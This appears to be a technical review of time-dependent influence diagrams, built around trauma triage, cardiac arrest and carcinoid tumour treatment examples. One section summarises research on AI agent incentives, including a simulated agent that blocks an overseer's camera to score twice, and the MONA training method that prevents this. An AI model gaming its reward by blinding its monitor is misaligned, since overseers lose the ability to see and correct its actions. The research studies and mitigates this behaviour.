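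Travel times are often uncertain too, so Horvitz and Seiver average the loss from delay over the possible times for each route, given the locations and the time of day. Suppose a patient's chance of survival drops by 0.4 only if he arrives after 30 minutes. One route always takes 28 minutes. Another takes 10 or 40 with equal probability, an average of 25. The second route is faster on average, but it lowers his overall chance of survival by 0.2, while the first does not lower it. Uncertainty about the wait helped the driller, but it can be a serious disadvantage when there is a fixed deadline.

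Paramedics may also not know when the injury happened. Suppose the probability of survival is 0.90 with immediate treatment, 0.85 after 30 minutes and 0.60 after an hour. Waiting another half-hour lowers it by 0.05 if the injury has just happened and by 0.25 if it happened 30 minutes ago. If the two are equally likely, the expected drop is 0.15. Horvitz and Seiver handle this uncertainty with a probability distribution over how long the condition has lasted. Their formula chooses the best treatment for each duration and then averages the results, which is right only if the doctors will know the duration when they choose. If they won't, the formula should average over the durations for each treatment first, then choose the treatment with the best average.

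When losses build up at a constant rate, the loss from further delay does not depend on when the delay starts. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) assumes a constant rate in a later use of the measure, to decide when a computer should interrupt someone about an email. This assumption would be risky for patients, because trauma surgeons' estimates of survival did not change at a constant rate over time.

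Paramedics can also treat a patient on the spot before they leave. Horvitz and Seiver represent this as a change in the effective delay:

effective delay = t + (time the treatment takes) − (time it removes from the course of the condition)

Suppose fluids take 10 minutes to give and offset 15 minutes of bleeding in the abdomen, but do nothing for bleeding in the skull. With a 30-minute journey, the effective delay is 25 minutes for abdominal bleeding and 40 for skull bleeding. If each minute of delay reduces utility by 0.01 for abdominal bleeding and 0.02 for skull bleeding, stopping to give fluids gains 0.05 if the bleeding is in the abdomen and loses 0.20 if it is in the skull. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if abdominal bleeding is more than four times as likely as skull bleeding. The formula is convenient, but it requires converting every effect of the treatment into minutes.

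### What may change during the wait

The ECDA formula uses the same probabilities for acting now and for acting later. It still allows for changes in the patient's condition, because H is the condition at the start and the survival curve covers its further course, such as growing blood loss. The expert can also include in the curve the chance that a patient with a minor injury develops a more serious one, although this is easy to overlook.

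New information is a bigger problem for the formula. In the breathing example, suppose the wait reveals for certain which problem the patient has. The doctor can then ventilate only in the severe case, and acting later is worth (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 1.0) = 0.88. Acting now is worth 0.83, so waiting gains 0.05, whereas the formula gives a loss of 0.04. The formula overstates the loss from waiting whenever useful information that could change the treatment would arrive in the meantime.

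Whether later information is useful depends on the setting. Vista-II had an "auto-freeze" option that stopped updating the fault probabilities once one of them was high enough. Barry and colleagues explain that the evidence for some faults is convincing at first but later resembles that of a different fault, so the early evidence is more reliable. In trauma care, by contrast, Horvitz and Seiver's network includes signs, such as worsening circulation, that a paramedic can recognise only by watching the patient for a while.

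Their program also recommends further findings to check, based on their value of information. As with the driller's seismic test, the harm from waiting for a check can outweigh its value. Suppose a check could show whether Patient 1 has bleeding in the skull, and the ambulance had to wait for the result. With probability 0.1, the result would mean taking him first, which would raise his chance of survival by 0.5 and lower Patient 2's by 0.1, so the check is worth 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 expected survivors. If losses build up steadily, each minute of waiting reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.005, so the check is worth making if it takes less than eight minutes. A static diagram can represent this choice with an added decision node, but the ECDA formula alone does not include it.

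The formula also assumes that the later action will be the best one available. A mistake would lower the value of acting later and so raise the cost of delay. The ECDA is therefore a lower bound on that cost, although Horvitz and Seiver give this assumption as their reason for calling it an "upper bound". In the breathing example, if the hospital had a 0.2 probability of wrongly choosing ventilation after the delay, the cost would rise from 0.04 to 0.05. Their own extension for mistaken treatment also raises the cost. Mistakes can do far more damage when treatments conflict. Horvitz and Rutledge describe patients whose low blood pressure comes either from heart failure, which requires removing fluid, or from a loss of blood volume, which requires adding it.

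The network also simplifies each case by giving the patient one primary problem. Horvitz and Seiver acknowledge that it can't represent the greater urgency of having several problems at once, which is a serious limitation when the patients are accident victims.

### How well the method works

The paper shows how to build and use such a model but gives little evidence that the model improves triage. Horvitz and Seiver developed the network with trauma surgeons and obtained the survival curves from experts. They report only one case, the motorcyclist, and do not give the network's diagnostic accuracy, compare its rankings with those of paramedics or surgeons, or report any effect on patients' survival. The evaluation of Vista was also informal. Horvitz and Barry say that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, and Barry and colleagues say that the settings worked well in tests but give no figures.

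The lack of testing matters because small errors in the curves can change the decision. If Patient 2's chance of surviving internal bleeding fell to 0.8 instead of 0.7 after 30 minutes, waiting would lower each patient's chance of survival by 0.05, and the ambulance could take either one first. Horvitz and Rutledge found the same sensitivity in Protos, a program that weighed the benefit of further computation against the harm from delay. In some of its medical cases, a slightly different rate of decline in utility changed the recommended treatment.

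## A cardiac arrest modelled minute by minute

A survival curve represents delay well when the first treatment largely decides the outcome. During a cardiac arrest, however, a doctor chooses a treatment, sees within a minute or so how it affects the heart rhythm, and chooses again. The best choice each time depends on what she can do next, which a single delay variable cannot represent. A dynamic influence diagram represents this dependence by using separate variables for each minute.

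### Copying the diagram for each minute

*Efficient Temporal Probabilistic Reasoning via Context-Sensitive Model Construction* (Ngo, Haddawy and colleagues, 1997) models cardiac arrest using probabilities from an emergency physician. The user chooses a treatment plan, and the model predicts its results. The model has four chance variables: heart rhythm (with seven possible values), blood flow to the brain, the number of minutes the brain has gone without blood, and brain damage. The treatments are cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), an electric shock and three drugs.

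An analyst makes a static diagram of this problem dynamic by creating a time slice for each minute, joining the slices with time-lagged arcs, and adding up their utilities. In Ngo and colleagues' model, the chance variables depend on each other as follows.

| Variable | Depends on, in the same minute | Depends on, from the minute before |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | – | Heart rhythm, treatment |
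| Blood flow to the brain | Heart rhythm | – |
| Minutes without blood flow | – | Minutes without blood flow, blood flow |
| Brain damage | Minutes without blood flow | Brain damage |

The middle column lists the instantaneous arcs and the right column the time-lagged ones. The arc from rhythm to blood flow is instantaneous because blood flow is judged to respond to the rhythm in much less than a minute.

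More slices do not always require more probabilities. To predict the next rhythm, the model needs 7 × 7 probabilities for each of 12 combinations of treatments, or 588 in all. The model is stationary, meaning that the same 588 apply to every minute. If the probabilities differed from minute to minute, six minutes would require 3,528.

Ngo and colleagues use the model to compare two plans for a heart-attack patient in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that pumps almost no blood. Both plans begin with CPR and add the drug lidocaine at minute 3. The probability of a normal rhythm at minute 6 is 0.43 if CPR stops when the drug starts, and 0.52 if CPR continues for a while alongside it. A diagram with a single treatment node can represent this difference only if each complete plan is a separate option. With 12 treatment combinations in each of six minutes, there are about three million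 plans, not counting those that depend on what the doctor observes along the way.

The copies need not be identical. *Tradeoffs in Constructing and Evaluating Temporal Influence Diagrams* (Provan, 2013; first presented in 1993) considers patients with suspected appendicitis. A surgeon who waits will see clearer symptoms, but if the appendix perforates meanwhile, the risk of death rises from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 42. Provan's full model covers more than 50 symptoms and test results, but his diagram for one patient starts with seven and adds others in the second slice, when the patient loses his appetite and his abdominal muscles tighten. Provan also suggests using time-lagged arcs only for the variables that drive the illness, such as inflammation, and letting the symptoms follow from them within each slice. This makes the diagram smaller, but doctors can seldom measure inflammation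 directly and lack detailed models of how it progresses.

### The Markov property

Most dynamic diagrams have time-lagged arcs only between neighbouring slices. They therefore assume the Markov property, which means that anyone who knows the present state can predict the next one without knowing the earlier ones. If Sₜ stands for the values of all the chance variables in slice t, then

P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Sₜ₋₁, …, S₀) = P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

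When there are decisions, the treatment at time t also appears as a condition on both sides.

In Ngo and colleagues' model, a patient in ventricular fibrillation who receives CPR and adrenaline has a 0.6 probability of still being in fibrillation a minute later. The Markov property makes this probability the same whether the fibrillation began one minute ago or ten. A doctor who believes that long fibrillation is harder to stop would need to add its duration to the state.

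Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that the Markov property belongs to a model and not to the system it describes. If the future depends on a limited number of past states, an analyst can always build a larger model that has the property. Here, the count of minutes without blood flow allows the model to have the property even though brain damage depends on how long blood flow has been absent as well as on whether it is absent now. The count has only seven values (none, one to five minutes, and "sustained"), whereas a record of whether blood flowed in each of the last five minutes would have 32.

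Such a summary is not always available. Provan reports that a memory of one step does not adequately describe acute abdominal pain, and that a longer memory requires more arcs, more data and more computing time. *A computational scheme for Reasoning in Dynamic Probabilistic Networks* (2013) assumes that the slices have been chosen so that the Markov property holds, which leaves the analyst to make sure that it does. For example, if a drug takes three minutes to act, a model with one-minute steps has to include the time since the dose.

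### Solving from the last decision backwards

*Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (Tatman and Shachter, 1990) showed how to solve such diagrams efficiently when the utility is separable, meaning that it is a sum or product of smaller utilities that each depend on only a few variables. The diagram represents the sum or product with a super value node, whose parents are other utility nodes. The method, dynamic programming, solves the last decision first and then uses the result to solve the decision before it.

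*Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (Shachter and Peot, 2013) goes through the procedure for a problem with two decisions. Suppose a patient is in fibrillation and the doctor can give a shock at step 1, step 2, both or neither. The figures are invented. A shock restores a normal rhythm with probability 0.5, and without one the rhythm recovers with probability 0.1. A normal rhythm lasts until the next step with probability 0.9 if the doctor gives no shock. Each decision contributes a utility of 10 if the rhythm is normal one step later, and each shock subtracts 5.

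At step 2, if the patient is still in fibrillation, a shock is worth (0.5 × 10) − 5 = 0 and no shock is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so she gives no shock. If the rhythm is normal, leaving it alone is worth 9. These two values, 1 and 9, are all she needs from step 2 in order to solve step 1:

shock at step 1: 0 + (0.5 × 9) + (0.5 × 1) = 5

no shock at step 1: 1 + (0.1 × 9) + (0.9 × 1) = 2.8

She should give the shock at step 1. In a diagram with only one step, withholding the shock would score higher, by 1 to 0, because the diagram would leave out the benefit of a normal rhythm in the following minute.

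The advice not to give a shock at step 2 has the same cause. The model ends one step later and includes no value for the patient's condition after that. The usual remedy is to add a final utility for the patient's prospects when the model ends.

The Markov property and separability both reduce the work. Under no-forgetting, the doctor at step 2 remembers the first rhythm, the first treatment and the present rhythm, which have eight possible combinations. Because of the Markov property, she needs only the present rhythm, so her policy has two entries. If she could not observe the rhythm directly, earlier readings would matter and the history to remember would grow. Separability keeps the utility tables small, since each of the two decisions has a table with four entries, while a single table for both would have 16. With ten decisions, the separate tables would have 40 entries in total, and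 the single table would have more than a million.

In *Dynamic programming in influence diagrams with decision circuits*, Shachter and Bhattacharjya (2012) give each separate utility its own weight, so an analyst can discount later benefits without redrawing the diagram.

### Xiang and Poh's time-critical diagram

Drawing every slice by hand is slow, and a fixed set of slices is hard to revise. Xiang and Poh therefore give their time-critical dynamic influence diagram two forms, a condensed form for building the model and a deployed form for solving it. The condensed form has seven parts:

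1. a master time sequence, such as minutes 1, 2 and 3;
2. decision variables, each with its own sequence of times taken from the master sequence;
3. chance variables, each with its own sequence in the same way;
4. utility functions, also with a time sequence;
5. instantaneous arcs;
6. time-lagged arcs;
7. a probability distribution for each chance variable at each of its times, given its parents.

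Each variable appears only once in the condensed form. Solid arrows are instantaneous arcs and broken arrows are time-lagged ones. A broken arrow may lead from a variable back to itself, as it would for heart rhythm. In a static diagram this would be a forbidden loop, but here it becomes a chain from one minute to the next. A computer can produce the deployed form as follows:

1. Create one slice for each time in the master sequence.
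2. Copy the variables and the instantaneous arcs into every slice.
3. For each time-lagged arc, draw an arrow from the parent in each slice to the child in the next.
4. If a variable skips some times, set each missing value equal to its most recent one. Then remove the nodes that no longer affect anything of interest and fill in the probabilities.

After adding a super value node, the analyst can solve the resulting diagram with existing methods. The fourth step allows slow and fast variables to appear in the same diagram. In one of Xiang and Poh's examples, the master sequence has four times, but one variable has values only at times 1 and 3, so its value at time 2 is copied from time 1.

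Time-lagged arcs can also lead into a decision node, for example to represent a result that reaches the doctor one step late. The conversion joins only neighbouring slices, so a delay of three one-minute steps would need extra nodes to carry the result forward.

Xiang and Poh use the same cardiac-arrest problem as Ngo and colleagues, with three steps one minute apart. They report no probabilities, utilities or recommended treatments. The example shows how to construct the diagram but provides no evidence that using it would improve treatment.

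### A five-minute threshold in a three-step model

Brain damage becomes likely after five minutes without effective circulation. Steps 1 and 3 are two minutes apart, so the model ends before a patient whose heart stops at step 1 could have gone five minutes without circulation.

The model can still include the threshold because the count of minutes without blood flow may start above zero. Ngo and colleagues start it at two minutes for their heart-attack patient and at five for a drowning victim. The table shows the count for patients whose blood flow does not return.

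| Minutes without blood flow at step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | Sustained |
| 5 | Sustained | Sustained |

Only patients who have already gone at least four minutes without blood flow can cross the threshold within the model. For a patient who has just collapsed, the risk of brain damage by step 3 is negligible under every treatment, so a utility based on damage at step 3 cannot separate good treatments from bad ones. The final utility has to include damage that would occur after step 3. At step 3, a patient who has gone two minutes without blood flow and still has no circulation should have a lower utility than one whose circulation has just returned.

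The alternative is to add time steps. Ngo and colleagues model their drowning victim up to minute 6, with CPR and the drug atropine as treatment, and find a probability of 0.80 that he has no brain damage, 0.19 that the damage is mild and 0.01 that it is moderate.

A static diagram could include the time since the patient collapsed as a chance node, like the month of the rival's move in the driller's problem. But it would have only one copy of that node, so it could not represent how the time increases between treatments.

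### Choosing the length of a step

Xiang and Poh also give a coarser version of the example, which keeps steps 1 and 3 and omits step 2. This cuts the number of slices by a third, but the doctor can no longer act at step 2. Suppose a shock restores circulation with probability 0.5, and restored circulation continues. In the finer version, the doctor can see at step 2 that the first shock has failed and give another, so the probability of circulation at step 3 is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. In the coarser version it is 0.5. If a drug restored circulation within two minutes with probability 0.6, it would wrongly appear better than shocks in the coarser version.

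The analyst also has to change the probabilities when the step length changes. If a patient has gone four minutes without blood at step 1, and the coarser version still adds one minute per step, the count at step 3 is five and the patient never crosses the threshold. If it adds two minutes per step, it counts both minutes as lost even when circulation returned halfway through. Xiang and Poh propose choosing between versions by weighing decision quality against computing time.

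Boutilier and colleagues note that a model's steps match units of time only if every action takes one unit and some action, possibly doing nothing, occurs at every step. A model of cardiac arrest with one-minute steps therefore works best for treatments that the doctor can start, stop or judge every minute.

### A reading that goes out of date

A patient's heart rhythm can change between the reading and the treatment, unlike the rock under the oil driller's land, which stayed the same while he waited for his report.

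Suppose a monitor shows that a patient is in a treatable state, and the reading is right with probability 0.95. The state lapses with probability 0.2 each minute and does not return. Treatment is worth +10 if the state still holds and −10 if it does not, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the doctor treats the patient n minutes after the reading, then

probability that the state still holds = 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ

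expected value of treatment = (20 × that probability) − 10

The expected value of treating is 9 at the moment of the reading, 5.2 after one minute, 2.2 after two and −0.3 after three. The best choice changes from treating to doing nothing after about 2.9 minutes, even though the reading is equally accurate and comes before the treatment in every case.

A static diagram gives the value 9 whatever the delay, because it uses one node for both the state the monitor measures and the state the doctor treats. A dynamic diagram has a separate node for the patient's state in each minute. For a single known delay, the analyst needs only two of these nodes, one for the state at the reading and one for the state at the treatment, so the static diagram is again easy to repair.

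Time slices become more useful if the doctor can check again. Suppose a second reading is perfectly accurate but takes a minute to arrive. If it shows that the state held when she took it, the probability that it still holds a minute later is 0.8, and treatment is then worth 6.

| Minutes since the first reading | Probability that the state holds | Value of treating now | Value of taking a second reading first |
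|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.49 | −0.3 | 2.9 |

She should treat at once if the first reading is no more than a minute old, and take another reading if it is two or three minutes old. If the diagram allowed only one reading, her best choice would be to treat after two minutes and to do nothing after three.

### What later time slices reveal about incentives

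Researchers also use influence diagrams to study how an AI system's objective may shape its behaviour. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, whose arrows must represent cause and effect. In the paper, a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, a different decision could change the system's expected utility through the decision's effect on X alone. A diagram allows this incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

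Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply this rule to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain reward. In an ordinary reinforcement learner, training favours the actions that lead to the largest total reward over all the remaining steps. Action aᵢ affects the state sᵢ, which affects the reward rᵢ and the next state. For every later step j, the unrolled diagram therefore contains the path

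aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

From this, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the learner has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end. A one-step diagram contains only aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢ, so an analyst who used it would miss the later incentives. In the cardiac-arrest model, the same rule means that a doctor who cares about brain damage at step 3 has a reason to control blood flow at the earlier steps.

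These incentives matter when the reward is imperfect. Farquhar and colleagues test a simulated agent that is meant to score by moving one block on a small grid in view of a camera. The agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera, which helps only because of what the agent can do later.

Their remedy, MONA, trains the system on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards no longer count towards the objective for the current action, so the system has a control incentive only on the present state and the two immediate rewards. A one-step diagram therefore describes a system trained with MONA fairly well, but it leaves out much of what matters about an ordinary reinforcement learner.

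*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases. With MONA, there was no camera-blocking, and the agent behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one, in much shorter training runs, there was still no camera-blocking, but the agent behaved as intended in at most 11.9% of cases.

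Under the theorem, a missing path means that there is no incentive, but a path means only that one is possible, and the diagram does not show how strong it would be. Everitt and colleagues' rule also applies to one decision at a time, so the analyst has to treat later actions as following fixed policies. The absence of an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted system could begin a harmful sequence by accident if its first step brought an immediate reward. They also found that the problem could return when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, which adds a path in the diagram from the action through later states to the present reward.

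### Rewriting a timed problem as a static diagram

A defender of the static form can argue that none of this requires a new kind of diagram. The deployed form of Xiang and Poh's model is a directed graph without cycles, made of chance, decision and utility nodes. The times appear only in the variables' names, so "rhythm at minute 2" is an ordinary chance node, like Weather in the umbrella problem.

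This argument is correct for any finite number of steps. The methods for solving the two kinds of problem also overlap. *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams* (Hansen, 2021) combines a standard method for solving influence diagrams with one for decision processes that have a fixed number of steps and a state that the decision maker cannot fully observe. The argument fails if the process has no last step, because the static diagram would then need infinitely many nodes. A dynamic model can instead repeat the rule for a single step.

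The main drawback of rewriting is the size of the resulting network. Ngo and colleagues' general network has 42 nodes, one for each of six variables at each minute from 0 to 6. With ten-second steps it would have 222. Provan notes that an exact solution can take prohibitively long as the network grows, and that approximate solutions can be just as hard to compute. Ngo and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by building only the part of the network needed to answer a particular question, which has between 7 and 28 nodes.

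Rewriting also leaves the length of a step out of the graph. The same nodes and arrows could represent three minutes or three years, and only the probabilities would differ. The treatable state that lapses with probability 0.2 in one minute lapses with probability 0.36 in two minutes and about 0.11 in half a minute. If the analyst halves the step but keeps the probability at 0.2, the state lapses about twice as fast as it should, and the mistake can't be seen in the graph.

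Events inside a slice remain simultaneous however many slices the model has. Instantaneous arcs can put them in order, as *Temporal Action-Graph Games* (2012) does by placing the decisions in each step before the chance events, but the arcs cannot put any time between them. If the doctor treats the patient 30 seconds after the first reading, treatment is worth about 7.0. A model with one-minute steps that puts the reading and the treatment in the same slice gives a value of 9. The error does not change her decision, because treatment is clearly worthwhile at either value. With five-minute steps, a reading and a treatment three minutes apart could also share a slice, and a doctor who followed the model would give a treatment that does more harm than good.

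## A slow disease treated over years

A cancer patient may face a new treatment decision every few months for years. An analyst can model these decisions with time slices, as for a cardiac arrest, but two difficulties grow with the number of steps. The patient's history soon becomes too long for a policy to use in full, and the risk of getting worse may depend on how long the patient has been stable.

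Both difficulties arise in a model of carcinoid tumours, which usually start in the midgut and often produce hormones. *A Markovian Model for Carcinoid Tumors* (van Gerven and Díez, 2010) describes the model and its solution. The disease is slow compared with a cardiac arrest, but the model covers the high-grade form, which is so aggressive that patients rarely live ten years.

### A model with three-month steps

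Patients return to the clinic every three months, so each time slice represents that interval. At each visit the doctor chooses no chemotherapy, a reduced dose or a standard dose. The reduced dose is 75% of the standard one, according to van Gerven, Díez and colleagues in *Prognosis of High-Grade Carcinoid Tumor Patients using Dynamic Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams*. The model has the following chance variables.

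| Variable | Values or meaning | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| General health | Six levels, from 0 (normal) to 5 (dead) | Yes |
| Tumour mass | Amount of tumour in the body | No |
| Tumour response | Whether the tumour is shrinking, stable or growing | No |
| Chromogranin A | A substance in the blood that rises with tumour mass | Yes |
| Bone-marrow depression | A severe side effect of chemotherapy | Yes |
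| Bone-marrow history | Whether the patient has ever had that side effect | Yes |
| Treatment history | Recent three-month periods of chemotherapy, from 0 to 3 | Yes |
| Age and sex | Risk factors for death from other causes | Yes |

Chemotherapy can improve a patient's health by shrinking the tumour, but it can also damage the bone marrow and cause a fatal infection or internal bleeding. Its effect depends on earlier treatment. If the tumour has just shrunk, more chemotherapy is expected only to keep it stable. If the doctor stops treatment, the drugs still have 70% of their normal effect three months later.

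The model measures utility in quality-adjusted life years and subtracts a small amount for chemotherapy. Three months in normal health count as 0.214 and three months in intensive care as 0.109. The model discounts later benefits by a factor of 0.95 a year, or about 0.987 per three-month step.

### Too many histories to remember

Under no-forgetting, a policy needs an entry for every possible history. Suppose a doctor makes one of four possible observations at each visit and then chooses one of three treatments. At the tenth visit she has made ten observations and chosen nine treatments, so the number of possible histories is

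4¹⁰ × 3⁹ ≈ 20.6 billion

With three-month steps, the tenth visit comes only 27 months after the first. Unlike the heart rhythm in the cardiac-arrest example, the tumour's mass is hidden from the doctor, so old observations still contain evidence about it.

Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, drop the no-forgetting assumption. In their limited-memory influence diagram, the decision maker knows only the variables with an information arc into the present decision, so anything she needs to remember from earlier must have such an arc.

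In their example, a farmer raises a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and can give it an injection for 100 kroner. The test detects the disease with probability 0.8 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1. If the farmer keeps records, his policy for the third month needs 32 entries, one for each combination of three test results and two earlier treatment decisions, but it needs only two entries if he knows just the pig's age and the latest result.

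Lauritzen and Nilsson use single policy updating to find a strategy, which is a policy for every decision. The analyst starts with any strategy and replaces the policy for one decision with the best one available, keeping the others fixed. She repeats this for each decision in turn and stops when a full round brings no improvement. For the farmer without records, the first round goes as follows.

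| Step | Expected return (kroner) |
|---|---|
| Start by injecting at random in every month | 644 |
| Month 3: inject only after a positive test | 667 |
| Month 2: inject only after a positive test | 690 |
| Month 1: never inject | 727 |

A second round changes nothing. The best strategy with full records has an expected return of 729 kroner, so forgetting costs this farmer only 2 kroner on average.

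The search can also lose value because it guarantees only a local maximum, a strategy that no change to a single policy can improve. Suppose a patient needs two doses, and the doctor giving the second does not know which drug the first doctor used. Two doses of drug A have a value of 8, two doses of drug B have a value of 10, and one of each has a value of 0. If the search starts with A for both doses, changing either one alone lowers the value to 0, so the search stops at 8. If it starts with each doctor choosing A or B with equal probability, B is better for the second dose, with an expected value of 5 against 4 for A. B is then better for the first dose too, and the search reaches 10. Lauritzen and Nilsson recommend random starting strategies, although these do not always avoid the problem.

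For the pig, they checked all 64 strategies that are possible without records and confirmed that 727 is the highest return. They also identify diagrams in which the search cannot stop at an inferior strategy. If one decision has a policy that is best whatever policies are chosen for the other decisions, the analyst can fix that policy and turn to the next decision. If every decision can be settled this way, the result is the best strategy that the limited memory allows.

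### What the doctor remembers in the tumour model

The tumour model summarises the past in two memory variables. Bone-marrow history records whether a single event has ever happened. Treatment history goes up by one after each three-month period with chemotherapy, to a maximum of 3, and down by one after each period without it. The doctor's policy can depend on the patient's present health, treatment history and bone-marrow history, which gives 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 situations for a living patient.

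With three treatments to choose from in each situation, there are 3⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible policies. The same policy applies at every visit, so the best entry for one situation depends on the entries for the others. Single policy updating would have to search all the policies. *Selecting treatment strategies with dynamic limited-memory influence diagrams* (van Gerven, Díez and colleagues, 2007) found this intractable and instead changed one entry at a time, which takes at most 120 evaluations a round. It also used simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse policy, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

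van Gerven and Díez ran the annealing search 20 times from random starting points, evaluating each policy over 40 steps, or ten years. Every run led to the same policy, with an expected utility of 1.795. Changing single entries afterwards raised this to 1.798, which is about as good as two years in normal health. The resulting policy depends on the patient's health and bone-marrow history but not on treatment history, so the doctor could have done without one of the two memory variables when choosing a treatment.

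The 2007 and 2010 papers report that doctors already use this policy. This is weak evidence for the model, because an expert physician helped build it. The paper on prognosis also attributes a different policy to the physician, which depends on treatment history and pauses chemotherapy after two consecutive periods. van Gerven and colleagues used that policy to predict the survival of two patients over five years. The physician thought the prediction was somewhat too optimistic for a 75-year-old man in poor health and somewhat too pessimistic for a 50-year-old woman in better health.

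### Replacing the history with a probability

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, handles memory differently. It consists of hidden states, actions, observations and rewards, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the decision maker then observes. She summarises her whole history in a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. If b(s) is her present probability for state s, then after action a and observation o her probability for state s′ is

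b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief, and the other terms apply Bayes's rule to the new observation.

For the pig, the belief state is a single number, the probability that it is ill, which starts at 0.10. An untreated pig is ill the following month with probability 0.9 if it was ill before and 0.2 if it was healthy. The probability of illness is 0.90 after positive tests in both of the first two months, and 0.69 after a negative test followed by a positive one. A farmer with records should inject the pig in the second month if both tests were positive, but if the first was negative, he does better to wait until the third month. A farmer without records sees only the second month's positive test, so he has to make the same choice in both cases.

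A belief state contains everything in the history that matters for later decisions, so this method loses nothing. The difficulty is that a probability can take infinitely many values. Fortunately, a finite number of straight lines can represent the value of the best action at every belief. An injection lowers the probability that an ill pig stays ill to 0.5 and that a healthy one falls ill to 0.1. In the third month, if the probability of illness is b, the expected returns are

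no injection: 860 − 490b

injection: 830 − 280b

The farmer should inject if b is above 1/7, regardless of the history that led to that value. Earlier decisions usually need more lines, and Hansen warns that in the worst case the number of lines grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps.

van Gerven and Díez compare the two methods for the tumour model, but only conceptually. They leave a numerical comparison to future work, so nobody can tell from their results how much utility the limited memory costs. As a POMDP, the model would have two hidden variables, tumour mass and tumour response. Its policy would assign treatments to regions of probabilities for these variables, combined with the values of the observed ones. A doctor would find this much harder to use than a rule based on health and past side effects.

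Belief states do not make the two memory variables unnecessary either. In the model, past treatment and past bone-marrow damage affect the patient's later health as well as what the doctor knows. An analyst who removed the memory variables would need new hidden variables for how well each patient responds to chemotherapy and how prone he is to the side effect, whose probabilities might be just as hard to obtain.

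### Combining histories and beliefs

Hansen compared the running times of the two methods on a problem about a robot in a maze. The robot starts at a random place in a maze of 23 cells and has ten moves to reach a goal. At each step it can sense only which neighbouring cells are walls, so several places look the same. With 13 possible observations and four moves at each step, there are 52¹⁰, or about 145 quadrillion, histories. The standard method for influence diagrams could not solve even the last step after many hours. The method based on belief states solved the whole problem in less than a second, using 123 linear functions in all.

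The standard method fails because it must eliminate every hidden variable before solving the last decision, which leaves a table with an entry for each history. Hansen's combined algorithm can solve a decision while some variables are still hidden, by finding the best choice for each belief about them. It can also switch between belief states and histories. Belief states work well near the end of a problem, when histories are long, and histories work well near the beginning, when there are few of them.

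This flexibility is useful when effects or observations are delayed. In Hansen's modified maze, a robot that bumps into a wall cannot move at the next step. Its next position then depends on its previous position and move as well as its current ones, so the problem no longer has the Markov property in its original variables. The combined algorithm adds the missing variables automatically. Its first table for the last decision has (4 × 23)² = 8,464 entries instead of 52¹⁰. It can handle any delay with a fixed maximum length, but longer delays require more past variables and larger tables.

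### How long a patient has been stable

The second difficulty concerns how long a patient stays in one state. Suppose a stable patient gets worse with probability 0.1 each month. The mean time until he gets worse is 1/0.1 = 10 months. If he has already been stable for two years, the mean remaining time is still 10 months, because the monthly probability does not depend on how long he has been stable. His risk of getting worse in the next three months is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27 in either case.

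Now suppose that stable periods last 9, 10 or 11 months, with equal probability. The mean is again 10 months, but a patient who has just become stable has no risk in the next three months, while one who has been stable for seven months has a risk of 0.67. If a preventive treatment is worthwhile only when this risk is above 0.5, the model with a fixed monthly chance never leads to treatment, whereas the correct policy is to start after seven months.

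A semi-Markov model gives each state its own distribution of time spent there. When a patient enters state i, the next state is j with probability pᵢⱼ, and the stay lasts t months with probability fᵢⱼ(t). Both may depend on the treatment a. If R(i, a) is the expected utility during the stay and γ is the monthly discount factor, the value of entering state i is

V(i) = maxₐ { R(i, a) + Σⱼ Σₜ pᵢⱼ(a) fᵢⱼ(t | a) γᵗ V(j) }

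In this equation the doctor chooses a treatment when the patient enters a state and keeps to it until the patient leaves that state. The solution therefore cannot include starting preventive treatment after seven stable months unless the analyst adds the time already spent in the state or a decision about how long to wait. The same mathematics can describe a single action of random length.

Ordinary time slices can represent this example if the analyst adds a count of stable months, like the count of minutes without blood flow in the cardiac-arrest model. The monthly risk is then zero for eight months, 1/3 in the ninth, 1/2 in the tenth and 1 in the eleventh. Medical modellers often do this with "tunnel states", one for each month since an event. Three conditions followed for 24 months would need 72 states. *Markov Influence Diagrams* (Díez, Yebra and Bermejo, 2017) avoids these extra states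 by representing the patient's history with separate variables.

Around 1990, Berzuini proposed a diagram organized by events instead of months. Some nodes stand for the times at which events happen, and others for the patient's state at those times. For a patient who changes state three times in ten years, the diagram needs three nodes for dates and four for states, whereas monthly slices would need 120 copies of each variable. The diagram works best for a short, known sequence of events, because the analyst has to provide nodes for each one. It contains only chance nodes, so the analyst can use it to predict the course of a disease but not to choose a treatment.

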